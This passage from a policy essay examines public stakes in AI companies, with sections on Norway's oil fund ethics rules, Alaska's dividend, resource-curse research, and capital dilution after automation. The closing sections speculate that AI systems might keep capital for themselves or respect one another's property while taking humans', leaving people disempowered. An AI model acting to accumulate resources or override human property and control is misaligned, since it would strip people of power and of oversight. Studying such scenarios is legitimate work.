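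The Israelis moved left and the Finns moved right, but both groups moved towards policies they could expect to benefit investors. Czechs who kept their voucher shares were also more supportive of market reforms. If AI shares had a similar effect, citizens might become more sympathetic to AI companies even before the dividends were large enough to matter. The effect would probably be small, though, and someone who votes for a right-of-centre party may still want strict rules on AI.

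People sometimes do choose principles over money when asked directly. For *Get Real!* (2021), Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets worked with a Dutch pension fund that let its members vote on whether it should press companies harder on social and environmental goals. Two-thirds were in favour, and their support didn't depend on expecting to make money. But the members who voted may be unusually idealistic, and they weren't being asked to give up a fifth of their pensions.

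### Norway's ethics rules

A government that owns shares for its citizens has to make the same choice. Norway made it in advance by requiring its wealth fund to avoid companies involved in serious wrongdoing, such as severe human rights abuses. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which ones to exclude, and the central bank decided. The bank excluded 88 companies on the council's advice between 2015 and 2025, according to the council's publication *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*. A fund that sells its shares loses its votes, but the threat of public exclusion can still put pressure on a company.

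In the summer of 2025 Norway's oil fund sold its shares in several Israeli companies and in Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israel had used in Gaza and the West Bank. The Trump administration protested. On 4 November Norway's parliament voted 85 to 17 to change the fund's divestment rules (Bloomberg, *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments*, 2025), and three days later the government suspended ethical exclusions.

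The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, said his main reason was that selling one of the technology giants would undermine the fund's purpose as a broad investor and could threaten the welfare state, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). The council had been planning to look at Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, which a UN expert had accused of giving Israel wide access to their cloud and AI technology. The seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15 per cent of the fund's shares.

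The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's announcement, *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), gives other reasons, namely that supply chains have become more complicated and that it has become harder to tell military technology from civilian technology. Stoltenberg also acknowledged that the United States had raised concerns about the Caterpillar sale. More than half the fund's assets are in the United States, but the government denied that it had acted out of fear of upsetting the Americans, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*.

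The fund would have used the money from selling the seven technology companies to buy other shares. If the seven had then risen by ten percentage points more over the next year than everything else it owned, the return on its shares would have been about 1.5 points lower, a loss of roughly $22 billion, or nearly $4,000 for each Norwegian. If they had done ten points worse, the fund would have gained about as much. Norway suspended the rule to avoid a possible loss rather than a certain one, and perhaps also to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

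Critics thought the decision showed large companies that they were safe. Arild Hermstad, the leader of Norway's Greens, said it meant that "if you are a big enough company, you can do whatever you want". *The Norwegian Pension Fund Hits Pause on Responsible Investing*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a similar complaint and suggests the government was worried about future exclusions over social media and AI.

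Under the temporary rules, the council reports its concerns privately to the central bank, which can talk to a company, vote against its board or sell its shares for investment reasons. Between the suspension and mid-October 2026, the fund didn't sell its shares in any company on ethical grounds.

On 15 October, a government-appointed committee proposed requiring Norway's Oil Fund, in most cases, to try to influence a company before excluding it. The council would still judge how serious the wrongdoing was but would no longer recommend a response, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The committee would also let the fund invest in companies that make nuclear weapons for Norway's allies.

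The council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, said he would resign if the government adopted the proposals, because they would make the council a powerless advisory group (ABC Color, *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza*, 2026). The government expects to present its own plan in spring 2027. The Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes it needs to pass its budget, have attacked the committee's report, while the right-wing Progress Party has welcomed it, according to News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026).

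*Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* (Tollersrud, 2026) quotes the Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu, who thinks that weakening the council invites politicians at home and abroad to put more pressure on Norway. This is a good argument. A company that knows the fund won't sell has much less reason to fear an investigation, and Norway has too few votes to make up for losing that threat.

Norway is one of the world's richest countries, and its parliament had unanimously declared that ethics and returns were equally important. A poorer country that depended on AI dividends would probably find it even harder to keep such a rule.

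### When the regulator is also a shareholder

A government can also restrain AI companies by passing laws, and critics of public ownership fear that a government that owns shares will pass weaker laws. Kalash calls a small public stake "political insurance", because giving away the shares may cost a company less than strict regulation or a forced break-up. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies also want protection from competition.

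The danger grows with the size of the stake. The safety rule in the earlier example would cost the US government about $2.5 billion in tax and share value if it held a 5 per cent stake, and about $6 billion if it held the 50 per cent that Senator Sanders wants. A good regulator should take the company's costs into account whoever owns it. The stake does damage if ministers notice the $6 billion loss but not the harm that the rule would prevent, which may come years later or fall on people in other countries.

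Governments seem to regulate what they own more leniently. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones were more likely to break environmental laws and less likely to be penalized. But most of them belonged to local governments, and a fine would have come out of the budget for public services. A national government with a minority stake in a rich AI company might be less lenient.

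Defenders of public ownership can reply that shares give a government information and control that a regulator lacks. A regulator may not know which documents to ask for, and may hear about a new AI model only when it is nearly ready for release. A director can see the plans much earlier and question the executives. Directors can also stop a dangerous product that no law forbids, whereas passing a new law might take years.

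There is some evidence that shareholders' control is real. After Argentina nationalized its private pension funds in 2008, the government became a shareholder in many listed companies and gained the right to appoint directors at some of them. Barraza, Rossi and Ruzzier (2021) studied the effect on the value of those companies, and their results suggest that investors expected to receive less money. Investors evidently expected government directors to make a difference, but that doesn't mean the difference would be good for the public.

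A government can't easily use what its directors learn, because they must normally keep the company's secrets, even from the government that appointed them. If the separate fund that Kalash wants is truly separate, its directors can't warn the regulator about what they learn at board meetings. If they can warn the regulator, ministers may also be able to use that connection to protect the company.

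Governments can get much of the same information without owning anything. American bank examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, and a law could put inspectors inside AI companies. Control is the better argument for ownership, but it applies only to large stakes, not the 5 per cent that companies have offered.

Companies may also try to please a powerful shareholder without being asked. In *Investing in influence*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues found that after an investor buys a large stake in an American company, the donations that the company's political action committee makes to candidates become more like the investor's own. The pattern is stronger when the company's managers face a controversial shareholder vote. If a government fund were the largest shareholder, managers who wanted its support might start favouring the party in power.

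### Owning a slice of everything

Some supporters of shareholder activism think a large fund can restrain a harmful company without giving up any income. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed this argument in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). They use the term "universal owner" for a fund that owns a small part of almost every company. If one company makes money by damaging the others, a universal owner also bears the losses.

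Suppose an AI company would earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model early, but criminals would use the model for cyberattacks that cost other listed companies $30 billion. A fund that owns 1.5 per cent of every listed company would gain $150 million and lose $450 million. It should vote to delay the release even if its managers care only about returns. More generally, a universal owner like this fund should oppose anything that lowers the combined profits of the companies it owns.

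Large index managers may already behave a little like this. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (José Azar and colleagues, 2021) found that companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street owned more shares tended to reduce their carbon emissions afterwards. But the managers might have had other reasons, such as pleasing clients who care about the climate.

The argument fails when the harm falls on people or organizations outside the fund's portfolio. If hospitals, city governments and small private businesses suffered $25 billion of the $30 billion in damage, the fund's companies would gain $10 billion and lose only $5 billion, so it should vote for the early release. Norway's fund invests only abroad, so its managers could ignore harm to Norwegian companies.

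A fund that owns shares across the whole market also has a reason to dislike competition. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found that American air fares were higher on routes where the same investors owned more of the competing airlines, though other economists dispute this. An investor with shares in all the leading AI developers might likewise want them to stop undercutting one another. Weaker competition could make AI more expensive, but it could also make the companies less likely to rush out unsafe models to beat their rivals.

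A universal owner is least useful to people whose jobs AI replaces. Suppose a public fund for 200 million adults owns half of every company. New AI systems cut total wages by $100 billion a year, raise profits by $80 billion and save customers $20 billion. The fund gains $40 billion, so managers who seek the highest return will vote for the new systems. The average adult gains $200 from the fund and $100 from lower prices but loses $500 in wages, a net loss of $200 a year.

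Letting the adults vote for themselves might not change the result. If 20 million workers lose $5,000 each and nobody else's pay changes, the other 180 million adults are each $300 better off and can outvote the workers nine to one.

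## Public wealth and the accountability of governments

The 20 million workers who lost that vote could still ask their government for help, and a government that needs their taxes has a reason to get them back into well-paid work. That reason weakens if the government lives on income from AI companies, and a public stake in those companies would bring it more of that income. Broad ownership could therefore give citizens more leverage over companies but less over the state.

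### Why governments might answer to taxpayers

In early modern England and France, kings needed money for wars, and taxpayers demanded a say in return. Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien explained in *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985) why some taxpayers got more of a say than others. A king could easily tax land, because its owners couldn't move it. Merchants could hide their money or take it abroad, so he had to offer them policies they liked.

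A rentier state doesn't have to bargain like this. It gets much of its income from foreigners who buy something, usually oil, that only a few of its people help to produce. More than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Libya has at times come from oil, as the political scientist Michael Ross (2001) notes in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*

Ross describes three ways oil might hinder democracy. Governments can use oil revenue to keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. They can also spend it on more police and soldiers. And growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that tend to lead to democracy. Some specialists doubt the tax argument. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

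### The intelligence curse

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine (2025) think in *The intelligence curse* that governments and companies look after ordinary people mainly because they need them. They expect AI to reduce that need in many countries, as oil has in some. They expect the effect to be stronger with AI, because a country whose oil will run out has a reason to prepare its people for other work, and AI doesn't run out.

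Irwin, Wu and Barez use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show how the tax base would shrink (*Position*, 2026). Let k be the capital share of income, and let e measure how much taxable work falls when taxes rise. The most that taxes on labour can raise, as a fraction of national income, is

(1 − k) / (1 + e × (1 − k))

With e at 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of national income when the capital share is 40 per cent. The limit falls to 22 per cent at a capital share of 75 per cent, and to 5 per cent at a share of 95 per cent. Governments now collect much less than 46 per cent of national income from labour, so they might not notice the limit until automation was well advanced.

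Irwin and colleagues want governments to replace the lost money with a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that sold $50 worth of tokens would owe $5. They want the tax passed soon, before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens.

A government funded by token taxes would still depend on AI for its revenue. But Irwin and colleagues would tax only sales to final consumers, so the government would collect more when ordinary people could afford more AI services. This would give it some reason to care about their incomes, unless most of them lived on government payments, in which case it would mainly be taking back its own money. A token tax would also be harder to avoid than a profit tax, because the government would collect it wherever people used the AI. If a government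 relied on taxing profits, AI companies that could move their profits abroad would have leverage over it, as merchants once had over kings.

Oil income alone doesn't determine how a government treats its people. The Intelligence Curse cites a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. (Irwin and colleagues are therefore wrong to include Oman among the oil states where most people live in abject poverty.)

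Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt, as Oman's rulers did. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work once governments have advanced AI, because governments could then find rebels early and use drones against them. Drago and Laine see more hope in good institutions, or in keeping people economically useful. Norway is their example of good institutions, but it was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil.

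### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He measured a country's reliance on oil as its fuel exports divided by the size of its economy. In 1995 this was 34 per cent for Saudi Arabia and 13 per cent for Norway. Countries that relied more on oil scored lower on democracy, even after he allowed for other differences such as income. The pattern also appeared outside the Middle East and among exporters of other minerals, but not among exporters of farm products. Farming employs many more people, and the money usually goes to them rather than to the state. Ross found at least limited support for all three of his explanations.

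Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed with Ross in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). A badly governed country may attract little industry, which leaves oil as most of its economy, and may be undemocratic for the same underlying reasons. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of oil, but one has an economy of $20 billion and the other of $200 billion. Ross's measure, oil exports as a share of the economy, is 50 per cent for the first and 5 per cent for the second.

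Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. They looked at oil income per person and the share of government revenue that came from natural resources. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they earned more from oil.

Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data. They accept that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but find that since about 1980 oil has made dictatorships much less likely to become democracies. They argue that oil's effect changed because, in the 1970s, governments in developing countries took over oil profits that foreign companies had been keeping.

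If that explanation is right, state ownership of AI companies carries a political risk. Oil did the most political damage once governments received the profits themselves, and a federal fund with half the shares in every AI company would give a government access to AI profits in much the same way.

However, most of this evidence concerns countries that were already undemocratic. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross says there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, but that is different from turning democracies into dictatorships. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada stayed democratic while natural resources helped them industrialize, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. An established democracy could probably receive a lot of AI income without collapsing.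 But AI, unlike oil, might be able to replace soldiers, police and civil servants.

### Paying the money out and taxing it back

One remedy is to give the money to citizens and make the government tax it back. Martin Sandbu proposed this for natural resource revenue in *Natural Wealth Accounts* (2006). Each citizen would receive an equal share in a personal account, and the government would have to tax it to pay for public services. Todd Moss made a similar proposal in *Oil to Cash* (2011), under which governments would make regular, equal payments to everyone and tax the payments as ordinary income.

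Suppose a government receives $1,000 per person from AI companies and needs $600 of it for public services. It could keep the $600 and pay everyone $400, or pay everyone $1,000 and tax back $600. People end up with $400 either way, but if officials waste $100 of the $600, people who have just paid a $600 tax may be angrier than people who received $400. The taxpayers also know how much the government had to spend.

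Taxing payments that come from the government might make people more attentive, but it wouldn't give them the leverage that merchants had over kings. People who dislike a tax on their work can work less, hide their wages or move abroad. They can't do much about a tax on a government payment. If AI companies pay the government $1,000 per person, it can subtract $600 before it sends the money, and it still receives the $1,000 if people refuse to cooperate. Citizens would have to rely on their votes, as they do now.

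In *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), Laura Paler tested whether people watch tax money more closely than windfalls. In an experiment in a district of Indonesia, she described the local government's money to some people as taxes and to others as a windfall. Those who heard about taxes were more willing to monitor the budget and to act against the politicians in office. Her results also suggested that people could come to care about windfalls if they learned how the government was spending them.

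For *Oil and Aid Revenues Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes in Ghana and Uganda* (2019), Brandon de la Cuesta, Lucy Martin, Helen Milner and Daniel Nielson gave people the chance to demand that the government account for its money. They found people about as willing to do so for oil money and foreign aid as for taxes. In *Owning It* (2022), they argue that people monitor public money when they feel it belongs to them, which can be true of oil as well as taxes.

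These findings are encouraging for supporters of public AI wealth, because a law that gave every citizen an equal claim might create that feeling of ownership without any tax. But people in these experiments mostly responded to information about where public money came from. They didn't receive $1,000 and then watch the government take $600 of it. The experiments also don't show that governments listen when citizens complain. Alaska provides a longer test of how people react to such a loss and whether their government listens.

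### Alaska's dividend

Alaska received $900 million from an oil lease sale in 1969 and spent it within a few years, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Historical Timeline of the Fund and APFC*. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment, by 75,588 votes to 38,518, that put at least a quarter of the state's income from oil leases and royalties into a permanent fund. The state can't spend the fund's principal without another amendment, but it can spend the earnings.

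Governor Jay Hammond wanted to pay some of the earnings directly to Alaskans, partly because he thought people who received a cheque would stop politicians from raiding the fund. The first version of the dividend, in 1980, would have paid adults $50 for every year they had lived in the state since 1959. The US Supreme Court struck this down because it treated newer residents unequally. In 1982 the state paid $1,000 to each person who qualified.

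The law also set a formula for later dividends. The state adds up the fund's net income over the past five years, takes 21 per cent of the total and divides half of that equally among the people who qualify. If the fund earned $3 billion in each of the five years, the total would be $15 billion, and the state would set aside $1.575 billion for dividends, or $2,500 for each of 630,000 people. Because the formula uses five years of income, one bad year doesn't eliminate the dividend.

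Alaskans can't sell their future dividends. The state banned this by regulation in 1989 and by law in 1992, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. The ban stops moneylenders from buying poor people's future dividends, although a court can still seize much of a dividend to pay private debts. Since 2017, adults who apply for the dividend have also been registered to vote unless they opt out.

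#### The veto of 2016

After oil prices collapsed in 2014, Alaska had a large budget deficit. In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required. Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it, which cut the dividend to $1,022. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but it didn't hold one. Walker later called the veto the hardest decision he had made as governor, but said it was necessary to protect future dividends (Associated Press, 2017).

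One current and two former state senators sued, arguing that the law entitled Alaskans to the full dividend. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*. Alaska's constitution forbids lawmakers from reserving state revenue for a particular purpose in advance, so that each legislature and governor can decide how to spend it. The 1976 amendment made an exception for oil money going into the fund, but not for earnings coming out. The dividend therefore had to "compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The legislature had approved the money every year since 1982, and until 2016 it had always followed the formula.

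In 2018 the legislature also began to use the fund's earnings for the ordinary budget. It can spend up to about 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, which it divides between dividends and public services. The old dividend formula is still in the law, but it no longer determines how much people get.

| Year | Payment per person | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | The state last followed the formula |
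| 2016 | $1,022 | Walker vetoed almost half the money |
| 2020 | $992 | Governor Mike Dunleavy had budgeted for about $3,000 |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Oil prices were high |
| 2024 | $1,702 | The payment included $298 for energy costs |
| 2025 | $1,000 | It was the smallest dividend ever after inflation |
| 2026 | $1,200 | The payment included $200 for energy costs |

The amounts up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, and the latest amount comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). The comparison with inflation comes from KYUK's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). By April 2026 the state's House of Representatives had passed a budget with a $1,500 dividend, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026).

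The Alaska Permanent Fund was worth $83 billion in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Five per cent of that is about $4.15 billion, or roughly $6,600 for each dividend recipient. Recipients got $1,000 each, and most of the rest was available for the state budget.

### Did Alaskans defend their dividend?

Hammond was right that the dividend would protect the fund. In 1999 about 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services. The principal remains intact, and Alaskans have received a payment every year since 1982. A governor would find it very hard to abolish the dividend openly.

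Voters also punished politicians who reduced the dividend. Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising a full dividend. In 2020 the president of the state Senate, Cathy Giessel, and her colleague John Coghill lost Republican primaries to opponents who wanted larger payments. But Giessel won her seat back in 2022, the legislature has never gone back to the formula, and Dunleavy failed to get a guaranteed dividend into the constitution.

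The dividend's defenders kept losing partly because they wanted other things too. Alaska has had no state income tax since 1980, so a larger dividend means less money for schools or a new tax. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 costs a family of four $4,000, which is 10 per cent of a $40,000 income but only 1 per cent of a $400,000 income. A 3 per cent income tax would cost the poorer family $1,200 and the richer one $12,000. A family of four that earns more than about $133,000 would lose less from the dividend cut than from the tax, so it has less reason to fight for the dividend, even though everyone receives the same amount.

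Since 2016 the dividend has also become more like the favours Ross describes, because politicians decide the amount every year. The extra energy payments came in 2022, 2024 and 2026, all election years. This may be a coincidence, since oil prices were high in 2022 and lawmakers approved the 2024 payment a year in advance. But a government that can raise the dividend before an election has some leverage over the people who receive it. The U.S. Senate bill has the same weakness, because it would let Congress decide each year whether to pay anything.

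Alaskans could resist because they had free elections, but Iranians had much less power to protect their payments. In 2010 Iran cut fuel subsidies and began paying nearly everyone 455,000 rials a month. The amount stayed the same for more than a decade while prices rose roughly tenfold, so the government took back most of the payment's value without cancelling it.

A universal claim on public wealth can give voters a reason to defend it, but Alaska's voters protected the state's Permanent Fund much better than their own share of its earnings. An AI dividend that replaced people's wages would matter far more to them than a $1,000 dividend does to most Alaskans, and they would probably fight much harder for it. They would also have more to fear from a government that could cut it, and fewer ways to support themselves while they fought.

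## Whether the human share lasts: dilution and confiscation

Alaska has never spent the principal of its Permanent Fund, but a fund that keeps all its money can still lose influence through dilution. If other people's capital grows faster, the fund owns a smaller share of the economy every year, and its votes count for less. This can happen without anyone breaking a law. A government, or whoever has the power of one, could also confiscate the shares.

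### From owning everything to owning little

Beren Millidge thinks that if people owned all the capital when AI systems peacefully took over the work, people would probably grow richer but own a shrinking share of the economy.

He notes that economic revolutions change which capital matters. Before industrialization it was mostly farmland, and afterwards it was factories and railways. In an AI economy it might be chips, AI systems or something nobody has thought of yet, and today's shares could lose importance as farmland did.

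An owner could try to avoid this by buying a small piece of everything. Millidge replies that index funds mainly cover established companies, while new ones get most of the growth in an upheaval. Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent recently. They attribute the rise to technology that companies keep secret, which small investors can't value. Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold between March 2025 and its listing, when the public could first buy shares. Index funds got some of that gain through Amazon and Alphabet, which owned part of Anthropic. Millidge also expects many new companies to need little outside money, but Anthropic needed so much that its seven founders now own only about a tenth of it.

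His next premise is that owners lose value to newcomers because they don't know what the newcomers' plans are worth. A landlord who has watched a field grow wheat for 30 years can charge a farmer nearly all of the surplus, say £100 a year. A manufacturer who wants to build a mill there could afford £1,000, but the landlord knows nothing about mills. If he asks for £150, the manufacturer keeps £850 and can soon buy a field of his own. Millidge thinks investors financing AI-run businesses would be in the landlord's position, and that the AI systems could invest whatever they kept.

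Finally, small leaks compound. If newcomers get a fraction L of the capital each time it turns over, then after n turnovers the original owners have this fraction of their old share:

(1 − L)^n

The table assumes that a turnover takes as long as the economy takes to double.

| Leak per turnover | Turnovers until the share halves | Years if the economy grows 3 per cent a year | Years if it grows 20 per cent a year |
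|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 69 | About 1,600 | About 260 |
| 10 per cent | About 7 | About 150 | About 25 |
| 50 per cent | 1 | About 23 | About 4 |

Millidge guesses that established owners get less than half of the value in today's economy, which would put them at or below the bottom row. But most of today's newcomers are human founders, and the human share falls only if AI systems keep capital for themselves. If AI systems did exactly what their owners wanted, the gains would go to those owners. *How to Count AIs* proposes a legal requirement that identifiable people own AI-run companies, which would block the most obvious way for AI systems to keep capital, though those people might struggle to make the AI managers pay them.

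Citizens who want leverage also have reason to worry about dilution by human newcomers. A public fund whose share falls from 50 to 5 per cent loses its influence whether the rest belongs to AI systems or to 20 founders.

### What happened to the landlords

Millidge's main evidence is the fate of Europe's landed aristocracies, which owned most of the capital and ran most governments when the Industrial Revolution began. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players at best.

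British figures support him on the changing form of capital. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014), the French economist Thomas Piketty estimated that Britain's capital was worth about seven years of national income in both 1700 and 1910. Farmland made up more than half of it in 1700 but only a small part in 1910.

The landlords kept their wealth and power much longer than this suggests. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that more than half of the very richest people in Britain were landowners until about 1880, a century after industrialization began. David Cannadine writes in *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) that landed families also dominated nearly every cabinet until 1905. Some owned land that industry needed. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal to carry coal from his mines, and the Marquess of Bute built docks at Cardiff.

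Cheap American grain then pushed down farm rents from the 1870s. Politicians who answered to a wider electorate raised death duties in 1894, and in 1911 they took away the House of Lords' power to veto most laws. So the aristocrats lost power both because industrialists outgrew them and because more people got the vote.

Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins (2015) followed rare surnames through English probate records and found that families that were rich in 1858 were still richer than average five generations later. Rich families kept much of their wealth while the aristocracy lost its political power, which is roughly what Millidge predicts for people in general.

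Whether a century is enough time to prepare may depend more on how much the economy grows than on the number of years. Britain's economy grew roughly tenfold between 1780 and 1900. An economy growing 20 per cent a year would do the same in about 13 years.

### Funds that pay out too much

A public fund can lose ground even if it owns part of every new company, because it pays people money that other owners reinvest. Let r be the fund's yearly return, g the growth rate of the economy's capital, and p the fraction of its value that the fund pays out each year. After n years, its share of all capital is its original share multiplied by

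((1 + r − p) / (1 + g))^n

Suppose the fund earns 20 per cent a year, the same rate at which the economy grows, and pays out 5 per cent, the most Senator Sanders's bill would allow. The fund then grows by only 15 per cent a year, and its share of capital halves in about 16 years. By then the fund and its payments would be nearly ten times as large, so recipients might not notice a problem. But a fund that began with half the capital would have a quarter, and it would probably have lost its power to block decisions.

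The fund's share shrinks only if other owners reinvest nearly everything. If they also spent 5 per cent of their wealth each year, the fund would keep up. But people who live on the fund's payments have to spend them, while a billionaire can reinvest almost all of his returns.

Norway's rule of spending the expected return after inflation would do worse in such an economy, because it protects the fund's value but not its share. If the fund earned 20 per cent after inflation and the government spent it all, the share would halve in less than four years.

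If the fund paid out only 1 per cent a year, the human share would take about 83 years to halve. But people would at first receive a fifth as much money as they would from a fund paying 5 per cent, and their yearly payment wouldn't overtake that fund's for 47 years. Few elected governments could persuade voters to wait that long, especially voters who had lost their jobs.

A levy on what newcomers own would work better. Suppose the fund loses 10 per cent of its share at each turnover but receives 5 per cent of everything it doesn't own. If its share is s, its next share is

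0.9 × s + 0.05 × (1 − s)

This doesn't shrink towards zero. It settles at a third, because at that point the fund gains as much as it loses.

The Sanders bill partly provides such a levy, since it covers new share issues and new companies with large AI sales. But it specifies which businesses count, such as data centres and advanced robots. If the most valuable capital turned out to be something else, such as fusion power stations, the fund would own half of the businesses that used to matter most. A levy on every large company, whatever it made, would avoid this problem.

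A tax on profits already works a little like a non-voting stake in every company, including those not yet founded. It could protect the public's income from dilution, but it wouldn't give the public any votes.

### Will today's rich own everything?

Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, and Patel, a podcast host, expect the opposite of what Millidge does. They think the people who own the most capital will keep it after full automation, and everyone else will fall further behind.

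Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers, so accumulating it lowered returns and raised wages. Full automation would end this effect. Until now, founders with new ideas have also kept overtaking people with older fortunes. But if the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns, the new fortunes will go to the systems' owners. Nearly everything would eventually belong to those who started out richest, saved the most and took the right amount of risk.

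Whether Millidge or Trammell and Patel are right depends largely on whether AI systems work for their owners or for themselves, but someone with a few thousand dollars in an index fund does badly in both cases.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The highest recorded for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. For American stock ownership it is probably well over 0.9. If nearly all income came from capital, Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

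Their main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital in every country at once, because a country that acted alone would drive investment away, and higher returns would make this happen faster. An investor who moves only new investment would need nearly a decade to have twice as much capital in the low-tax country if returns are 5 per cent, but less than a year if they are 100 per cent. They want governments to redistribute capital itself, because sharing only the income would leave power with the owners. They also suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, so that nobody permanently loses the means to live.

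Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. For that to happen, unless machines could perfectly replace people at everything, capital would have to keep growing for ever, and each new machine would have to earn enough to attract savers. He thinks savers want 3 to 5 per cent a year, and that AI hardware could lose 30 per cent of its value each year as better models appear. Returns would have to stay above about 33 per cent a year however many machines there were. If returns fell below that, capital might take 70 or 80 per cent of income, and workers would keep some of their leverage.

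Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers. If savers insist on a 4 per cent return after tax, a 20 per cent tax means that companies must earn 5 per cent, so they build fewer machines and wages fall. A permanent levy on new companies has the same drawback. If investors need a 33 per cent return and the public takes a tenth of each company, the company has to earn almost 37 per cent, and some companies would never start. A single levy on existing companies does less harm if investors believe it won't happen again, but dilution would gradually reduce the stake it produced.

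In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson objects that new kinds of work have always appeared. In 1810, 81 per cent of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later 1 per cent did. He expects people to go on paying for things because a human made them. This may well keep many people employed, but people who do this kind of work, such as potters, can't disrupt much by going on strike.

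### Who enforces a title?

Thompson also finds it odd to imagine AI systems that can do everything but still obey the property laws of 2025. In *Dos Capital*, thezvi makes this his main objection to Trammell and Patel, arguing that a share has value only if other people or AI systems respect it. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on legal titles to waving a handwritten claim of ownership at the sea.

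The best argument against expecting confiscation is that society already respects the property of people who don't work. Retired people produce little, and many are too frail to fight, yet they keep their houses and shares. Working people expect to retire too, and a court that let someone take a pensioner's shares would frighten every bank, company and saver who relied on the same law. AI systems that used contracts and courts to trade with one another might leave human owners alone for the same reason. Guive Assadi, whom thezvi cites, proposes giving AI systems property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system.

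But retired people have votes and children, and the police who protect them will grow old themselves, whereas an AI system won't become human. Even with these protections, retirement savings haven't always been safe. When Argentina nationalized its private pension funds in 2008, it replaced millions of people's accounts with a promise of a state pension.

England's monasteries are a closer match for owners with great wealth and little power. They had held their land for centuries when Henry VIII, with Parliament's approval, closed them between 1536 and 1540 and took it. Other landowners didn't panic about their own titles, and many bought the monks' land. When Henry's daughter Mary restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she couldn't recover most of the land because its new owners were too powerful. So a government can confiscate one group's property without making everyone else's insecure, and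 property is much safer when its owners are influential.

thezvi thinks AI systems might likewise respect one another's property while they took humans'. He adds that if AI systems could own capital, they would end up with nearly all of it even without confiscation, because they would be the best investors. Without property rights, however, they would find it difficult to do business.

Trammell and Patel think people could keep some power even when nobody needs their work. They write that power may come from "being necessary for production" or from "being sufficient for destruction", and that AI might spread the ability to destroy widely, for example by making it easier to engineer a virus. They hope society could find a milder version of this threat, strong enough to give people a say but not to cause a global catastrophe. Jan Kulveit, who also wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied in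 a comment under their essay that a virus endangers people much more than a state run by machines. Such a state would have a reason to control or shrink a population that could make one. His objection seems right, and few people would want to live under such a threat even if it worked.

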